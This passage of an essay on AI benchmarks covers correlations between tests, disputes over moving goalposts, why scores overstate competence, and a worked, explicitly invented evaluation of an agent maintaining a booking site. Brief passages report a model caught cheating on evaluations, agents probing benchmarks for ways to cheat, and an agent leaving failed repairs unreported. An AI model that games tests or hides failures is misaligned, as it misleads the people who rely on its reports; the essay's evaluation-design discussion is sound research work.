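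Experiments on individual models can separate these explanations better than comparisons across thousands of models. If a general ability lies behind many scores, improving a model at one task should raise its other scores too. Shibaev and colleagues examined models trained on software repairs and found that their other scores mostly didn't rise. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which training on certain question-answering tests doubled scores on those tests and lowered scores on some other benchmarks.

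Broad training gives the opposite result. AlphaCode solved about twice as many contest problems when it first trained on a wide collection of ordinary text. This is evidence that something general carries over from one task to another, though it needn't be a single ability.

A correlation can be real and still stop holding once developers train for a particular test. Similarly, Fodor points out that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks.

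### Predicting scores on paid work

For the coding-interview argument, the most important question is whether scores on exams and puzzles can predict performance at work. Zhu examined a similar question using a July 2026 copy of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many companies under the same conditions. The study used 12 benchmarks. Zhu calls four of them, including GDPval, economic because they imitate paid work or require several steps with software tools. The leaderboard had scores on all 12 for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings.

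Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. After rescaling, each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The strongest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units; in random data of the same size, it would rarely exceed 1.79. The second accounted for only 0.91, below its chance threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the data contain one factor. The economic benchmarks didn't separate from the others even after Zhu removed the effect of each model's release date.

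In the second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, and tried to predict them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be chance, which suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one thing. But with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate here, the simple average did better than the three factors.

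These results are easier to reconcile than Zhu suggests by presenting them as opposite conclusions about the same benchmarks. A second dimension can be too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. The second dimension also isn't specific to paid work, since three factors improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks too.

The 77% is probably the more important number. That one average predicts the results so well is evidence against the claim that academic benchmarks have nothing to do with performance on work-like tasks. But the prediction is easier than it sounds, partly because the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, and Zhu did not try hiding all four together. Release date also accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Some of the prediction therefore reflects newer models being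 better at nearly everything, which doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

### Factors in models and factors in people

A factor describes how members of a group differ, so it contains no information about anything they all share. Interviewers don't test some abilities because nearly every candidate has them, and those abilities won't appear in any factor found in people. If every model in a study lacks an ability, the models' scores will correlate just as strongly as if they all had it.

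The factors may also group tasks differently. The label people give a test is evidently a poor guide to what it measures in a model. Ilić and Gignac first sorted their tests into four abilities that psychologists recognise in people, but the calculation based on those groups gave impossible results. They had classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short story, as a reasoning test. Its correlation with another of their reasoning tests was only 0.45, compared with 0.95 for WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag as a test of knowledge.

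Correlations show whether models rank similarly on different tests, but people who call a system generally able are usually describing how well it performs. If every model scored a tenth as much on a harder test as on an easier one, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. GPT-5.5 scored high on GDPval and low on the Remote Labor Index, but models could still rank in much the same order on both. Researchers have even reported general factors in dogs and deer. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they had no spatial tests. They also left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, their term for skill that comes from training.

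The studies can't show whether the same pattern would hold for abilities they didn't test. Two tests that correlate at 0.9 may both be unrelated to a third. Burnell and colleagues mention that their tasks might have missed creative writing. Zhu left the only image benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of these studies tested whether a system can learn a job over several months, although that is much of what an employer expects from a new engineer.

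### The goalposts dispute

People who agree about a model's scores can still disagree about what to do with the test afterwards. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, described what is now called the AI effect. When a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, critics decide that it didn't. If they do this every time, no result could change their minds. A 2026 comment in Nature argued that human-level intelligence has already arrived.

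Others think changing the test is often the right response. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutskever the month before, argued in a December 2025 essay that being wrong about what a test requires is a reason to revise the test. If you expected that only a system that could do most office work would pass, and a system passes but can't do the work, you were wrong about the test.

Fodor goes further and calls benchmark performance "highly unsuitable as a metric for generalisable competence". He argues that developers fit their models to the tests, that few test designers check whether scores predict anything useful, and that small changes to a question can make a model answer incorrectly. In one example he cites, GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions fell from 65% on a published set to 26% on newly generated ones. In another, adding an irrelevant detail to arithmetic problems lowered scores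 by up to 65 percentage points.

Fodor also compares how question difficulty affects people and models. On the hardest questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts did four times as well as non-experts, compared with twice as well on the easier ones. Language models scored about the same on the harder and easier questions. Fodor takes this as a sign that models answer in a different way from people, perhaps by using superficial patterns. Models do seem to answer differently, but it doesn't follow that they rely on superficial patterns, because a different method can still be reliable, as Deep Blue's was at chess.

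Much of Fodor's evidence comes from models that were already old when he wrote in February 2025. Irrelevant details lowered some models' scores by 65 points, but they lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17. Fodor thought there were strong reasons to doubt that reasoning models had largely overcome these weaknesses, and he wanted OpenAI's claims about contest programming confirmed on new problems. Seven months later, OpenAI's perfect result at the ICPC World Finals confirmed them. That result undercuts his doubts about contest programming, but it didn't test his separate objection that contests might not predict other work.

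McCorduck's complaint also fits some of the history, such as Kocijan and colleagues' claim that people had never thought chess essential to intelligence. Sceptics have also underestimated progress in forecasts precise enough to check, as Barnett did in his bet on AI milestones.

The complaint is weaker as a defence of the original tests. People can see Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess as a serious limitation without redefining intelligence. Revising a test is fair when the system that passed lacks something the test was supposed to guarantee, and other people can check that it is missing. Just asking for a higher score after every success doesn't meet that standard.

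A revised test is more convincing if its designers say in advance what results they expect. ARC Prize warned that o3 might do badly on the second version of ARC-AGI, and the released o3 did. ARC Prize also expected models to need more exploration than people in its games, but this was wrong.

Whether AI has reached human-level intelligence depends on which abilities someone counts. No person is good at everything, so a few gaps don't rule it out. But gaps matter more when they include things nearly any employee could do, such as noticing that a finished file is corrupted or admitting that part of the job is missing. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle this, because they only measure how models compare with each other.

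Patel's argument also applies to sceptics. When a system passes a test earlier than they expected, they may have overestimated what the test required, underestimated how fast AI was improving, or both. Barnett accepted both explanations when he conceded his bet.

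## Causes the cases share, and how to choose an evaluation

When a system passes a test but lacks the competence people expected, anyone revising the test needs to know why. Six causes explain most of the gaps between scores and wider competence since Deep Blue. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause weakened the broader claims people based on the scores. A dash means the cause mattered little or not at all.

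| Case | Exposure to the items or their type | Covers too little of the job | Scoring looser than real acceptance | Many attempts or special help | Tasks much shorter than the work | People or institutions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Strong | Strong | – | Some | – | – |
| Winograd schemas | Strong | Strong | Some | – | Some | – |
| Turing test | – | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | – |
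| APPS and programming contests | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Hiring tests | Some | Strong | – | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Bar and medical exams | Some | Strong | Some | – | Some | Strong |
| SWE-bench | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| ARC-AGI | Strong | Strong | – | Some | Some | – |
| Paid work and long tasks | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong |

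Exposure can mean training on the test items themselves or preparing for one type of task. GPT-4 had probably trained on the old Codeforces problems, since it solved those but not new ones. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, RoBERTa trained on 40,000 pronoun problems, and models that had mastered ARC's grids scored far lower on its games. Scoring was too loose in SWE-bench, whose tests passed patches that maintainers would have rejected. Some models also had special help: o1 got 128 attempts at each interview question, and GPT-4.5 was given a persona that doubled its success in the Turing test.

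As tests have come to look more like paid work, interaction with other people has increasingly become the part they leave out. In real work, maintainers have to accept a patch, patients have to describe their symptoms, and clients change their minds. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover a wide range of work but omit most of this interaction.

### Which causes better models have removed

Better models mostly no longer need memorised answers or huge numbers of attempts. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for one problem, whereas OpenAI's models solved all 12 new problems at the 2025 ICPC finals within the contest's time limit. Models can also do much longer tasks than they could in 2023, although METR's longest reliable measurements still stop at 16 hours.

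Limited coverage and missing people are problems with the test alone, so better models can't fix them. The bar exam would still have no client, and a coding contest would still have no colleagues. In the British study of people who asked chatbots about symptoms, better medical knowledge alone would hardly have helped, because most of the loss happened during the conversation and afterwards. Exposure to a type of task also depends on the test alone, since a developer can train any model on more tasks of the same type.

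How much loose scoring inflates a result depends on both the test and the model. A weak test will accept fewer wrong programs from a model that usually writes correct ones. But a more capable model may be better at finding loopholes, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

### Write down the claim and the decision

The question "Is this model good at law?" is too vague to test. A firm could instead ask whether the model can find the clauses in its supplier contracts that break a new rule, reliably enough for a lawyer to read only the clauses the model flags. That question names the task and the standard, and it shows that missing a clause would be the more serious mistake.

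Benchmark designers often don't make clear what their tests measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. In 78.2% of the papers, the researchers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The review covers papers from 2024 or earlier and excludes tests that companies released without peer review. A second expert reread 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so the percentages are approximate.

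A benchmark's name is not enough to tell you what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed no better than a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark. Ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a customer who relies on it may learn little about a model's bias.

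In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, said that unless someone has cheated, a high benchmark score shows only that a model can do other tasks like the ones in the benchmark. For GPQA, those tasks are self-contained graduate-level science questions, so a high score doesn't show how much a model would help a working scientist.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed but said it is hard to tell which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could solve questions like GPQA's to have much larger economic effects than models had when they scored about 50% on it. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark. Shibaev and colleagues' results support his caution, since models trained on software repairs often got worse at other tasks in one of the same codebases.

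Burnham's rule is safe, but it often leaves a buyer with a claim too narrow to base the decision on. The buyer then has to collect evidence about the rest of the job.

### List what the test leaves out

A buyer can list everything an employee did in a recent week and mark what the test covers. A coding interview would leave code review, documentation and design reviews unmarked. For each unmarked task, the buyer can find another test, have a person do it, or drop it from the claim.

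Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some tasks invented for the benchmark, such as fictional conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believed. Invented tasks can isolate one ability well, but they leave out more of the job than complete real-world tasks do.

The list should also include skills the test requires but the job doesn't. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which is difficult for some models regardless of the question. The reviewers recommend testing such skills separately or allowing retries. A model can fail one of GSM8K's arithmetic problems because it misreads the question, reasons badly or makes an arithmetic mistake. The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity when people use it to make claims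 about logical reasoning.

### Decide what a pass and a failure would show

Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would usually fail, and failing is good evidence that the ability is missing only if systems with it would usually pass. Systems with the ability will usually pass an easy test, but many without it can pass too. For example, someone who can't read a number plate at 20 metres shouldn't drive, but being able to read one doesn't show that a person can drive.

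This makes easy tests useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could carry out a complete cyberattack alone, and tests it on small puzzles that each require one step of an attack. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous capability. If 95% of those pass the puzzles and only 10% of the others do, the results are:

| | Capable of the attack | Not capable | Share capable |
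|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the puzzles | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| Pass the puzzles | 95 | 90 | 51% |

A failure is very reassuring here, even though the puzzles are much easier than an attack. Now suppose models improve until 99% of those that can't carry out the attack also pass:

| | Capable of the attack | Not capable | Share capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the puzzles | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Pass the puzzles | 95 | 891 | 10% |

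Almost every model now passes, and a pass leaves the probability of danger at the original 10%. The saturated test has not shown that these models are dangerous, but it can no longer show that one is safe. The developer needs a harder test, or has to take precautions as if the model had the capability. (The few models that fail are now a strange group, and the 36% depends heavily on the assumed pass rates.)

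Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on the assumption that the dangerous task requires the skill being tested. Newell, Shaw and Simon made a similar assumption about chess, but Deep Blue won in another way. The tester should also give the model every reasonable advantage, including good tools and many attempts. OpenAI's pass@128 was a poor way to compare o1 with job applicants, but it suits this purpose well because 128 failures are less likely than one to be the result of bad luck.

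Finally, the tasks must be possible to complete. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ruled out a "High" level of self-improvement capability. The low scores on OpenAI-Proof Q&A supported this conclusion less than they appeared to, because some of the problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. OpenAI had also run other tests, and its conclusion may well have been right. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe that a system card can be authoritative about the protocol a developer says it used but still not be independent evidence of how safe the model is compared with others.

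A tester who writes down these interpretations before seeing any scores will find it harder to call a failure unfair or a pass trivial.

### Use new tasks, then change them

Recent work from the buyer's own organisation is often the best source of new tasks. If the work finished after the model's training data ended and nobody has published it, the model can't have memorised the answers. Such work also resembles the job more closely than most public benchmarks do.

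In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reuse increases the risk of contamination and can carry over quirks of the original material. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Private tasks protect against memorised answers but not against training on the same type of problem. That may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private did not prevent saturation, though they had few private benchmarks to study. So the tester should also change the tasks, first in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a request or renaming a file, and then by requiring the same skill in an unfamiliar setting.

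In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made changes of the first kind to two benchmarks, GAIA (a set of general assistant tasks) and τ-bench (a customer-service simulation). They reworded each instruction five times, changed the format of data and made some software tools fail, then tested 15 models. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A real customer is much more likely to word a request differently than to repeat the benchmark's phrasing.

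When a model scores lower after a larger change to the task, it may have relied on familiarity with the original, or the changed task may be harder. Having a few people do both versions helps separate these explanations.

### Have experts judge some of the passes

A person who might have to accept the work should check a random sample of the outputs that passed the test. Only 13% of the benchmarks in the 445-paper review used human ratings, while 81% relied at least partly on exact matches to an expected answer. Exact matching works for arithmetic, but it can't show whether a patch is readable or an advertisement looks professional.

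The sample doesn't have to be huge, but a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. If experts read 30 passing answers and accept them all, the true share of bad ones could still be almost 10%. The experts should also review some human work without being told which work is human. The maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR rejected about a third of the original human fixes, and without that comparison the AI patches would have looked worse than they were.

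Evaluators should check the automatic scorer before relying on it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repairing broken online services, checked that every task passed with a correct repair and failed with no repair. It also used AI agents to look for ways to cheat. Experts should read a few failures as well, since many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 kept failing had faulty tests or descriptions.

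### Report reliability as well as the best result

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, but an agent that acts without supervision has to succeed every time. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of five independent runs, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on all five.

Two very different agents can also have the same 80% average. One might always succeed on four tasks in five and always fail on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. The first is easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each one. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. This score doesn't measure competence, since an agent that always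 fails also scores 1.

They ran each task five times and found that over 24 months of releases, the models' accuracy rose a lot but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right on average, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, so other agents might do better.

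The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how independently it works. An agent that unpredictably fails on one task in ten can be useful to someone who checks its work, but might be unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If two agents score 82% and 85% on 100 tasks, a buyer has almost no reason to choose one over the other based on those scores alone.

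### Match the conditions people had

To compare a model with people, the tester should record how much time, money, software and help each had. GPT-6 Astra cost several hundred dollars for each ARC-AGI-3 game, while a human tester cost less than $20. A company might pay several hundred dollars for an AI system to design a chip, but not to answer routine emails. The tester should also count the time people spend giving instructions and checking the results. Developers in METR's study badly misjudged this time when they estimated how much AI had helped them.

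The human comparison group also has to suit the claim. GPT-4's bar exam score ranked much higher against February candidates, most of whom had already failed the exam, than against people who had passed. An engineer who has maintained a service for five years is a harder comparison than a contractor seeing it for the first time, and the right choice depends on whom the agent would replace.

A customer gets the system with its usual features, so exactly equal test conditions aren't always the aim. The tester can report one result under matched conditions and another with those features, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

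### Leave room at the top and plan a replacement

In Epoch AI's discussion, Burnham said that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", though people often treat saturation as a crisis because a benchmark can take months and millions of dollars to build. He argued that even if models can do everything in a benchmark on the day it comes out, people have learned something definite about what AI can do. He thinks there will be something to measure as long as models fail at some useful tasks, and that developers can release a small trial version first to check whether the benchmark is already easy for models. He also gave the example of GPQA, which came out in late 2023 and lasted about two years despite the arrival of reasoning models.

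Adamczewski had just run into the problem himself while building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can read the documentation and run the original program. He expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest program they had definitely reproduced was a text formatter with about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, though nobody had timed one.

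Burnham and Adamczewski build benchmarks professionally, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but their argument is convincing for tests of useful abilities. A high score on MirrorCode still shows that a model can reproduce precisely specified programs, even if the benchmark no longer ranks models. The argument is much less convincing for tests that developers use to rule out danger, since those stop being useful when every model passes.

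A buyer can delay saturation by including tasks that no current system can do. Tasks near a model's level are the most informative. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model in which the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model being tested answers correctly. A question with a 50% chance is therefore about 13 times as informative as an otherwise similar one with a 98% chance. The researchers used this to choose different questions for different models, and got steadier and more valid results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the usual number of questions. They tested the method on fairly small models during training. It can't help when every available question is easy for the model.

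Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A company might replace its test every six months, or sooner if an agent passes 90% of the tasks. It can keep the old test to check that new versions of the agent haven't got worse at those tasks.

### Could an agent maintain a service for a month?

Suppose a firm runs a booking website. Its engineers handle about 12 incidents a month and are allowed 43 minutes of downtime, or 0.1% of 30 days. The firm wants to know whether an AI agent could look after the site for a month with no engineer on call. It writes the claim as follows: for 30 days, the agent can keep the site within its downtime limit, protect customers' data, and call an engineer whenever it can't fix something.

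Two published benchmarks test part of this. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues give an agent an hour to repair one of 20 faults in a running application. A repair counts only if the service works under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, the data are intact, and the agent made no unauthorized changes. The best system passed 64.3% of the time.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) inject about 60 faults into a running service over an hour, with around six active at once, then observe it for another half hour. The agent has to group related symptoms from a stream of alerts, find each cause and repair it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and hardly any repairs succeeded while the faults were still active. On an earlier benchmark with one fault at a time, agents had fixed up to 78.5% of the faults.

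Each fault is worth a third of a point for grouping its alerts correctly, another third for also finding the cause and the last third for also repairing it, so the 41.3 isn't the percentage of faults the agent repaired. An agent that grouped all the alerts correctly and found every cause but repaired nothing would score 66.7. The time limits were also harsh, since each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes and the agent had less than two minutes each time it was called. A slower agent might do better on a real site, where a fault usually stays until someone fixes it.

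Low scores on both benchmarks would be a good reason to reject an agent, but high scores would not establish the firm's claim. A month is 480 times as long as a 90-minute run, and neither benchmark tests whether an agent remembers a decision from three weeks ago, deals with a colleague's planned update, or notices that its earlier repairs are starting to conflict.

The firm decides in advance that it will let the agent work alone only if fewer than 1% of incidents end in a problem that nobody notices. To be 95% confident of this, it would need about 300 incidents with no unnoticed problems, which would take 25 months on the live site. It therefore injects faults into a private copy of the site, starting with 100, which can be enough to expose a poor agent. It bases most of the faults on its own recent incidents and includes some of a kind the site has never had. The agent and the engineers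 get the same tools and time. The firm also runs a month-long trial on the live site in which an engineer must approve everything the agent does.

**All the results below are invented for illustration.**

| Test | Agent | Firm's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faults on the copy, first attempt | 88 repaired | 94 repaired |
| The same faults, three attempts each | 71 repaired every time | Not tested |
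| Failed first attempts reported and handed over | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Sample of successful repairs, read by outside experts | 26 of 30 acceptable | 29 of 30 acceptable |
| 50 new faults, with services renamed and alerts reworded | 39 repaired | 46 repaired |
| 12 incidents on the live site in one month | 10 correct proposals, 1 handed over, 1 wrong | Made the final decisions |

The headline result, 88 repairs compared with 94, makes the agent look nearly as good as the engineers. The chance of a trouble-free month is very different:

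```
unreported failures             =  12 − 8       =   4 per 100 incidents
unacceptable "successes"        =  88 × 4/30    ≈  12 per 100
unnoticed problems              =  4 + 12       =  16 per 100
chance of none in 12 incidents  =  0.84^12      ≈  12%
```

About 3 in 100 of the engineers' incidents end in an unnoticed problem, so their chance of a month without one is about 69%. If the experts had not read any of the successful repairs, the firm would have counted only the agent's 4 unreported failures and estimated the agent's chance of such a month at 61%.

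These estimates are rough. They assume that incidents are independent, and some unacceptable repairs would never cause an outage. With only 30 repairs in the sample, the agent's true share of unacceptable ones could be from about 5% to 30%. But even at 5%, an unattended month would probably include at least one unnoticed problem. The comparison with the engineers is less certain, because it relies on their single unacceptable repair. The experts should read more repairs before the firm concludes that the agent is worse.

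The live month can't settle the matter either way. Even twelve correct proposals out of twelve would have been consistent with an error rate of 22% per incident. The trial also lasted only one month, and an engineer stopped the agent's one wrong proposal before it could cause trouble later. The live trial is most useful for revealing kinds of problems the firm forgot to include in the copy.

The firm can conclude that the agent repairs most single faults on its site but doesn't meet the standard for working alone. It could reasonably let the agent investigate every incident and make repairs that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a service, while an on-call engineer reviews the rest. It should then time the engineers' work with and without the agent, since reviewing repairs could take more time than the agent saves. When names and alerts changed, the agent's score fell from 88% to 78%,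 while the engineers' fell from 94% to 92%. With 50 faults, the agent's larger drop could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to run the tests again before any major change to the site.
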